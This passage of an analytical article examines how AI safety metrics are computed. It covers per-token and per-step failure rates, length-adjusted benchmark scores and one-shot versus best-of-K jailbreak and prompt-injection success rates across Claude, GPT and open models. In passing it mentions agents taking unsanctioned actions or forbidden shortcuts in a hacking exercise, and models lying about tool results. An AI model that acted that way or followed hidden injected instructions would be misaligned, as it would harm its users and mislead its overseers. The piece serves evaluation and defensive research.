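These models are now old, and Qi and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training to later tokens and often made the model harder to attack. Many newer models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this reasoning helps its models follow safety policies. If the reasoning determines whether a model refuses, most of the risk may be decided before the visible answer starts. The number of visible tokens would then be an even poorer measure of exposure.

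The measured attack success rate also depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model generate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing this number could change the rate by up to 30% under a scoring method common in earlier work, which searches the output for set phrases. Earlier papers had not used a standard length, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between them practically meaningless.

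An early cutoff can make a tester overcount or undercount successful attacks. If a model begins with "Sure, here is a guide" and refuses two sentences later, a tester who sees only the first sentence will probably count a successful attack. If the model begins with a refusal and then complies, the tester will count a safe response. Mazeika and colleagues set the response length at 512 tokens for every model and trained a classifier that depended less on the cutoff.

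Using the same cutoff for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how often longer outputs fail. With a constant hazard of 0.00001 per token, about 0.5% of a model's outputs would fail in a test that stops at 512 tokens, but about 4.9% would fail if the model wrote 5,000 tokens.

### Errors per claim and per response

Any factual claim in an answer can be wrong, so the number of claims is often a better measure of exposure than the number of tokens. OpenAI used both claims and responses as denominators when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. The test used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, so the results do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. It attributed the gap to GPT-5.5's tendency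 to make more claims per response.

If each claim has the same chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. OpenAI did not give e or n in its description of the result, so the numbers in this table are illustrative, with the 23% taken as a reduction in the error rate.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
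| Claims per response | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that a claim is wrong | 2% | 1.54% |
| Responses with at least one error | 33.2% | 32.2% |
| Average number of wrong claims per response | 0.40 | 0.385 |

The newer model's claims are wrong 23% less often, but with five more claims per response, the share of responses containing an error falls by only about 3%. That 25% increase in claims is enough to reconcile OpenAI's two figures.

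The 23% figure is ambiguous, however. Read literally, "23% more likely to be correct" means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 75% to 92.25%. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, GPT-5.4 must have been wrong in at least 18.7% of its claims. That is possible in conversations selected for errors, but it makes the 3% figure harder to explain. If GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response and 75% of them were correct, about 94% of its responses would contain an error. For GPT-5.5 to reduce that by only 3%, it would have to make about 31 claims per response. The 23% figure seems more likely to mean a 23% reduction in errors.

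The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A model that gets the date of a war wrong may then get the ages of its generals wrong. When errors cluster, fewer responses contain an error than the formula predicts, and the number of extra claims needed to reconcile the two figures changes.

The error rate per claim matters most to a reader who checks every claim before using it. The rate per response matters more to someone who follows an answer as a whole, such as a patient taking several medicines according to a chatbot's instructions, because one mistake may be enough to cause harm. A model could also lower its error rate per claim by adding obvious truths to each answer, without removing any errors.

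### Adjusting scores for length

Longer answers can also inflate scores for quality and safety. HealthBench is a test in which a grader awards points to a model's answers to health questions according to a list of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, even if the additional text makes it less useful. OpenAI therefore ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how much the score rose with length, and subtracted that amount:

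adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is in characters, and c is the number of points that OpenAI deducts for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The deduction is 2.99 points for the main HealthBench test, 3.92 for a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

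The results on the main test show how this differs from dividing by length. The last column is the unadjusted score divided by length, a measure OpenAI does not use.

| Model | Unadjusted score | Mean length (characters) | Length-adjusted score | Score per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 22.9 |
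| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 25.2 |

GPT-5.1 has the best unadjusted score but the worst length-adjusted one, because its answers are much longer than the other models'. Dividing scores by answer length also puts it last, but moves GPT-5.4 from last place to second just because its answers are short. Dividing assumes that an answer twice as long should score twice as much, but OpenAI estimates that going from 2,000 to 4,000 characters adds only about 12 points.

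A fitted length correction becomes less reliable for answers much longer than those in the data used to fit it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a medical model during training. In the first, a judge scored each criterion separately and the rewards were combined; in the second, the judge gave one overall score. On HealthBench Hard, the model scored 56.19 with the first method and 50.50 with the second. After length adjustment, the scores were 3.82 and 31.94.

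The first method had produced final answers about twice as long as the second's. If the developers used OpenAI's value of c, the average lengths were roughly 8,700 and 4,400 characters. The higher figure is about twice the longest average that OpenAI reported for its own models on any of these tests. The adjustment probably ranks the two methods correctly, since the first rewarded the model for covering every remaining criterion. But a deduction of 52 points depends on the straight line continuing far beyond typical answer lengths, and it is hard to believe that the model's medical advice was nearly worthless.

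Developers can also tune a system to the length correction. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-agent diagnostic system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters after they studied the length penalty on HealthBench Professional. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which alone raises the score by about 4.7 points if the content remains equally good. Shorter answers may well be more useful to doctors, as OpenAI intended. But in the paper's data, answers below 2,000 characters had the worst average rubric score, 0.47 out of 1, so shortening answers can also remove necessary information.

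If scores are adjusted for length, a short answer could earn back points lost through a dangerous mistake. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prevents this by giving every response with a safety-critical error a score of zero, whatever its length. It adjusts only the remaining responses for length, using a coefficient estimated from its own data. For one set of clinical scenarios, the neutral length is 1,151 characters, the median for the ten models tested.

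### Failures per step in long tasks

Length matters even more for agents, which can work through hundreds of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a person would need. He used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks has a half-life of one hour, and would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

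Under the constant-hazard model, the longest task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as the longest at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data, and found that the constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's own, which has one more parameter. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that an agent fails if it gets any of them wrong.

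People did better than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but halving the success rate every 1.5 hours gives about 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he says.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hazard stays constant when every step is equally hard. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

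To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which shows that length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, but past mistakes still made new ones more likely.

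The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer to their earlier answers while reasoning. Since many current agents use reasoning models, the rising error rate may be much less common now. The task was also artificial because it gave no credit for correcting a mistake, whereas a coding agent can often run its code, see an error message and try again.

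Ord's own later view moved in the opposite direction from Sinha and colleagues' result. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

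However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant within every task, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It will succeed at about 63% of 10-minute tasks. If a single constant hazard produced that rate, the agent would succeed at 39% of 20-minute tasks. It actually succeeds at 47%, because most of the successes come from the easy half.

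*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot rule out a rising hazard within tasks if the rates follow a Weibull curve or METR's usual curve. Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard rises. If it is constant, two runs of a 10-minute task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a 20-minute task is to succeed (for example, 47% in each case). The matching single task would be shorter than 20 minutes if the hazard rises and longer if it falls.

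Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses. In the older release, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the most capable models. The newer release was less clear. Zhao found such evidence for nine of the ten most capable models in the main analysis, but for none when using only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

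The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. Its result could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs. The paper gives good reason to doubt that the hazard falls, but it is weaker evidence that the hazard rises.

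All of this work measures failure to complete a task, but harmful actions may follow a different pattern. An agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to do damage, while a capable one may keep going until it finds a forbidden shortcut. In AISI's hacking exercise, some runs contained more than one unsanctioned action. One action may have made another more likely, but some runs may also have been riskier from the start.

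### When to use a length-based rate

A rate per token is the right one for planning review work. Suppose a company employs reviewers who each read 100,000 tokens of chatbot transcripts a day. A reviewer would find about two harmful answers a day from the first chatbot in the opening example, and one every five days from the second. The company needs those figures to decide how many reviewers to hire, even though the two chatbots are equally risky for someone asking a single question.

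Rates per step are useful for comparing agents whose runs differ in length. If one agent takes an unsafe action in 5% of its 50-step runs and another does so in 8% of its 200-step runs, their hazards are about 1 and 0.4 per 1,000 steps, so the second is safer per step. But if both agents were doing the same job, the second needed four times as many steps and exposed its user to more risk. The time a human would take to do the job, as in METR's data, is a better denominator for that comparison because an agent cannot increase it by working inefficiently.

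When the hazard may change during a run, analysts can estimate it separately at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that have up to 20 steps in which to make a "claim", the event that ends their run. It uses this model:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + Xβ

The hazard h(t) is the chance of a claim at step t, given no earlier claim. Each step has its own baseline α(t), so the hazard can rise or fall during a run. Xβ represents the effects of the experimental conditions. The analysis treats runs without a claim by step 20 as censored, meaning that no claim had occurred when observation ended.

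Censoring matters when safe runs stop at different times. Suppose 100 agents start work and 10 take an unsafe action in the first ten steps. Another 40 then finish safely, and 10 of the remaining 50 take an unsafe action in the next ten steps. The simple share is 20%. But the risk was 10% in the first ten steps and 20% in the next ten, so an agent that worked for all 20 steps had about a 28% chance of an unsafe action (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). This estimate assumes the 40 agents that finished early would have faced the same risk had they continued. If they finished early because their tasks were easier, 28% is a poor estimate for the longer tasks, and the analyst should estimate the risk separately for easy and hard tasks.

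## Rates per attempt and per goal

Each repeated request gives a model another chance to fail, as does each additional token or step. A goal is what an attacker wants from the model, and testers usually represent it with one plainly worded harmful request. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single sampled response to a prompt is harmful. The best-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses for the same goal is harmful.

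Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals met, although the name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. The two shares can differ widely, as with rates per response and per prompt, and a tester can raise the share of goals met just by making more attempts at each goal.

Some developers do use the term for the rate per attempt. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. The share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded was probably higher than 1.4%, but a reader could easily confuse the two figures because Anthropic calls the program a "Best-of-N attacker".

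### The best attack or any attack

Testers who try several attacks on each goal also have to choose whether to report the average attack's success rate, the best attack's success rate, or the share of goals met by at least one attack. Suppose there are ten attacks and ten goals, and each attack works on exactly one goal, with no two working on the same goal. The first two rates are both 10%, but the third is 100%.

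Researchers have called both the 10% and the 100% "Top-1". According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks counted a goal as met if any attempt worked. The paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, a tool for generating jailbreaks, instead reported the rate of the single best attack.

Choosing the best of several attacks and scoring it on the same goals used to choose it also inflates its success rate. If 50 attacks each have a 10% chance of working on any goal, and a tester tries them all on 100 goals, the most successful will probably work on about 17. On 100 new goals, the same attack would work on about 10.

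### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called GCG. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Huang and colleagues tested their own method by drawing eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. They generated only one response per prompt for GCG. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

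The comparison therefore fails the condition of conceptual coherence, because 0.89 is roughly the success rate when each prompt gets 392 attempts and 0.31 is the rate when each gets one. GCG had produced a series of 500 candidate attacks for each prompt, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them and counted the prompt as a success if any worked. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but readers cannot conclude that from these two rates.

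To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts, this time drawing 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random.

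More random sampling made harmful responses less likely for many prompts, but slightly more likely for prompts that had almost never drawn one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not over 49 tries, because repetition turns a small chance into a large one. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of 100 prompts always draw a harmful response and the other 80 never do. The one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If another setting gives the first 20 prompts an 80% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%.

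The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was a partial exception, since its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature. Huang and colleagues may therefore be partly right that some settings make models more vulnerable, but repetition accounts for much of the increase they reported.

A jailbreak that gets many attempts per goal should be compared with the same number of attempts using the unmodified prompt. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per goal but sampled the unmodified prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak had 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the same 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the remaining gap of 0.05 is not reliable. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model, so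 they may have been less effective than repeating the unmodified prompts.

Using the same K on both sides does not guarantee the other condition, measurement validity. For example, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses, or some test prompts may not be harmful.

### Why the average is not enough

If p is the one-shot rate for a particular goal, and attempts are independent, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. The best-of-K rate for a whole set of goals is therefore:

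best-of-K rate = 1 − average of (1 − p)^K

The best-of-K rate is an average over goals, so it depends on how p varies between them. Suppose the average one-shot rate is 2% and K is 50. If every goal has a 2% risk, the best-of-50 rate is 64%. If a tenth of the goals have a 20% risk and the rest have none, the average one-shot rate is still 2%, but the best-of-50 rate is only 10%, because 50 attempts will produce a success on nearly every vulnerable goal and on none of the others.

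For a given average one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every goal has the same risk. It is lowest when some goals always succeed and the rest always fail, and it then equals the average. A one-shot rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any best-of-50 rate from 2% to 64%.

A tester who makes one attempt per goal cannot tell these cases apart. Making two attempts per goal helps somewhat, because both attempts would succeed on 0.04% of goals if the risk were equal across goals and on 0.4% if it were confined to a tenth of them. But even 1,000 goals would yield an average of only 0.4 double successes in the first case and 4 in the second, so more attempts per goal are usually necessary.

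### Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors

Anthropic's prompt injection figures for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, show how uneven risk can be in practice. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often such attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. According to Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models from a competition in which thousands of people tried to break AI systems.

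The system card shows the results only as charts, but Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote out the numbers from Anthropic's launch announcement. The fourth column here is the rate we would expect within 10 attempts if every attempt carried the same, independent risk.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, if risk were equal | 100 attempts |
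|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |

If every goal had the same risk per attempt, the rate after 100 attempts would be above 99% for all five models. The measured rates are lower, especially for Opus 4.5, most likely because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. If 63% of the goals had a risk of about 7.5% per attempt and the rest had none, the rates for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures could fit these three rates equally well, so the match does not prove that 37% of the goals were safe. For the other four models, the same two-group calculation overestimates the ten-attempt rate by roughly 4 to 11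 percentage points, so their risk probably varied across goals in a more complex way.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Attacks may resemble one another, so when one fails the others tend to fail too. This would lower the success rate over many attempts even if all goals were equally hard. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise it instead. Repeating the test with a different set of attacks would help to separate the effect of similar attacks from that of hard goals, because both sets should tend to fail on a goal that is hard in itself.

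Anthropic's coding test was separate from the one that produced the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, although some press coverage, including VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, described those figures as coding results. The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker that adapts as it goes. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 0.3% chance of success, the rate with 200 attempts would be about 45%. Shade's adaptation should push the rate even higher, so the low result suggests that most of the coding scenarios were very hard for this attacker.

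The choice of K also changes how much better one model looks than another. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the coding rates were 17.7% with one attempt and 70.0% with 200. The first is about 60 times the rate for Opus 4.5, but the second is only seven times as high.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both kinds of rate for the same coding runs. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, after training on the same scenarios with earlier models. The last column shows how many scenarios Shade would have broken, on average, if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

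| Model, without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | Expected under equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 40 |

The row for Opus 4.8 with thinking is the clearest evidence of uneven risk. About 560 of its 8,000 attempts succeeded, an average of 14 per scenario, yet 17 scenarios had no successes. Chance alone could not produce that result if the risk were equal across scenarios and the attempts were independent. With thinking, Opus 5 had about a thirteenth of Opus 4.8's success rate per attempt, but more than half as many scenarios with at least one success.

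The two rates can rank models differently. Anthropic repeated the test with probes, which inspect the material an agent reads for hidden instructions. With thinking and probes, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.09% on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, so Sonnet 5 looks twice as safe per attempt. But Shade succeeded at least once in five of the 40 scenarios with Sonnet 5 and four with Opus 5, so Opus 5 looks slightly safer per scenario. That difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance.

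Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark behind the 4.7% figure because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. On the replacement benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards, and tested its own models without additional safeguards.

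### Outputs that appear once in thousands of samples

A few hundred attempts can still miss very rare responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks, and drew 10,000 responses to each request. An automated judge scored the responses, and those scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

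| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with any harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model gives a greedy response when it always picks the most probable next token. The second column is therefore not quite a one-shot rate, which requires ordinary random sampling. Even so, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful greedy response to only one of the 313 requests, but at least one harmful response to 56 of them with repeated sampling. For some requests, harmful responses appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of the models, as Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request.

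Judge errors could account for some of this increase. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, after 10,000 samples 63% of requests that draw only safe responses will appear to have drawn a harmful one. The same error rate would hardly affect a one-shot result. A high best-of-K rate at very large K is therefore much more convincing if people have checked the rare responses that the judge flagged.

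Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the chance of rare events. They made an altered copy of each model that gave harmful responses more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of responses drawn from the copy, and h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not. The original model produces x with probability p(x), and the copy produces it with probability q(x). A harmful response that the copy is far more likely to produce than the original is therefore counts very little.

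Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and a modified copy is 5,000 times as likely to give each harmful response. About 250 of 500 responses from the copy will be harmful. Counting each as 1/5,000 gives an estimate of 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

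Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This match is hard to check for the rarest outputs, because an output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. The researchers did not test models that reason before answering, so the rates in the table are weak evidence about the newest systems.

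The risk also depended heavily on wording. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites generally kept the meaning but could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's risk was about one in a million for the original request and 19% for the worst rewrite. A best-of-K rate for one fixed wording can therefore greatly underestimate the risk when someone can rephrase the request.

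Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among requests they had not yet tested. If a share F of requests have a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if F is 99.9%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds the level. The predictions were accurate when they estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and tested it on the other 70%. But they seem to have split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts, and predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

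### Ordinary users and persistent attackers

Someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer needs the one-shot rate, measured on questions like theirs. A best-of-100 rate would greatly exaggerate their risk. If they ask many different questions over a year, their chance of getting at least one harmful response is higher, but it depends on the risk of each question rather than on repeated attempts at the same question.

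A persistent attacker with one target needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the best-of-K rate, where K is the number of attempts the attacker can make. VentureBeat contrasts this attacker with a phishing campaign that tries millions of people once each. For the campaign, the one-shot rate of its chosen attack determines the expected number of victims. If an attacker puts hidden instructions on a web page that a million agents read, and the instructions work on 0.5% of them, about 5,000 agents will follow them. The attacker will choose the most effective instructions available, so an average over many attacks would underestimate the damage.

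The right K is often smaller than the number of attempts in a test. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the system's details and risk detection each time they try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Without the risk of a ban, it would be 63% after 100 attempts and would keep rising. But if banned attackers can open new accounts or share what they learn with others, K should include the attempts from all of those accounts and people.

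Best-of-K rates also assume that an attacker can recognise a success. This is easy if the goal is to make an agent send a file to a particular address, but someone who collects 100 sets of instructions for a dangerous experiment may not be able to tell which one would work. In Chouldechova and colleagues' replication, letting a scoring model choose the response lowered the success rate only modestly, but the scorer only had to recognise a harmful response, which is much easier than checking that instructions are correct.

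Testers can serve all these readers by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each goal. If the attempts are independent, readers can use those counts to calculate the one-shot rate and the best-of-K rate for any K smaller than the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because existing logs were not detailed enough for this kind of reanalysis.

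## How the choice of test prompts moves the rate

Two tests of the same model can give very different rates if they use different prompts. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published two figures for harassment, which covers abusive or threatening content directed at people. On a set of challenging prompts, GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of cases. On a sample resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the company estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break it. The rate on challenging prompts is about 320 times as high.

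A challenging set consists of prompts chosen because models have failed or are likely to fail on them. OpenAI built this one around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, after its older tests had become too easy to show progress. The rate is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but OpenAI warns that it does not represent average traffic. The 0.056% comes from representative traffic, sampled without regard to whether the model is likely to fail, so it better predicts what users will see. It is probably still too high, because it leaves out the filters and other safeguards that run alongside the model.

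The rates also have different denominators, since the 17.8% is a share of test conversations and the 0.056% is a share of turns. If a typical conversation had ten turns and no conversation contained more than one failure, about 0.56% of conversations would contain harassment, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 32.

No fixed factor converts one kind of rate into the other. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives both rates for GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5. "Production" here means real use by the public.

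| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in production, but someone who looked only at the challenging prompts would worry more about violence. In the last two rows, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing but still produced some of this content for ordinary users, so a perfect score on hard cases from the past does not limit how high the rate can be in real use.

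### Simulating a release

The 0.056% came from a method called deployment simulation. To forecast how a new model will behave, Williams and colleagues start with recent conversations between users and the previous model. They pick a user's message at random and discard everything after it. The new model writes the next response, and a grader (another model with fixed instructions) checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of responses that the grader flags. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

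They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

The sample represented only part of OpenAI's traffic. It left out users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees' chats and conversations with file attachments. It also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. A model that behaved badly mainly when reading uploaded documents would therefore look safer in the simulation than it was.

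The method also simulates only one response at a time. If a new model leads users to behave differently over a long conversation, the old conversations will not reflect the change. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare their simulation method with challenging prompts in nine categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and challenging prompts in seven (54%).

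Part of this gap comes from ties. The models failed none of the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change in any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, simulation scores nine out of ten and challenging prompts score seven. With the smaller changes included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. Simulation still does better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline percentages.

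In other cases the challenging prompts gave the wrong direction of change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, assistance with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in production, while failures on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Simulation got the direction wrong for one of the 13 larger changes, when both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1 but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

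Forecasting the size of each rate was harder. The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, meaning that they put them on record before looking at the results. They expected their forecasts to be more accurate than simply assuming the previous model's rates, and more accurate than forecasts based on challenging prompts. They also expected no new kind of misbehaviour to occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. They scored each forecast with this formula:

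loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real responses in the sample, and K is the number that the grader flagged. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate, K/N.

The results did not support the first hypothesis. Simulation had a lower loss than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). A few common categories dominate this average. Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple, from 65 to about 200 per 100,000 turns. But it forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts, and the real figure was 322, much closer to the previous model's rate of 268. Excluding only fabricated facts would have reversed the overall result.

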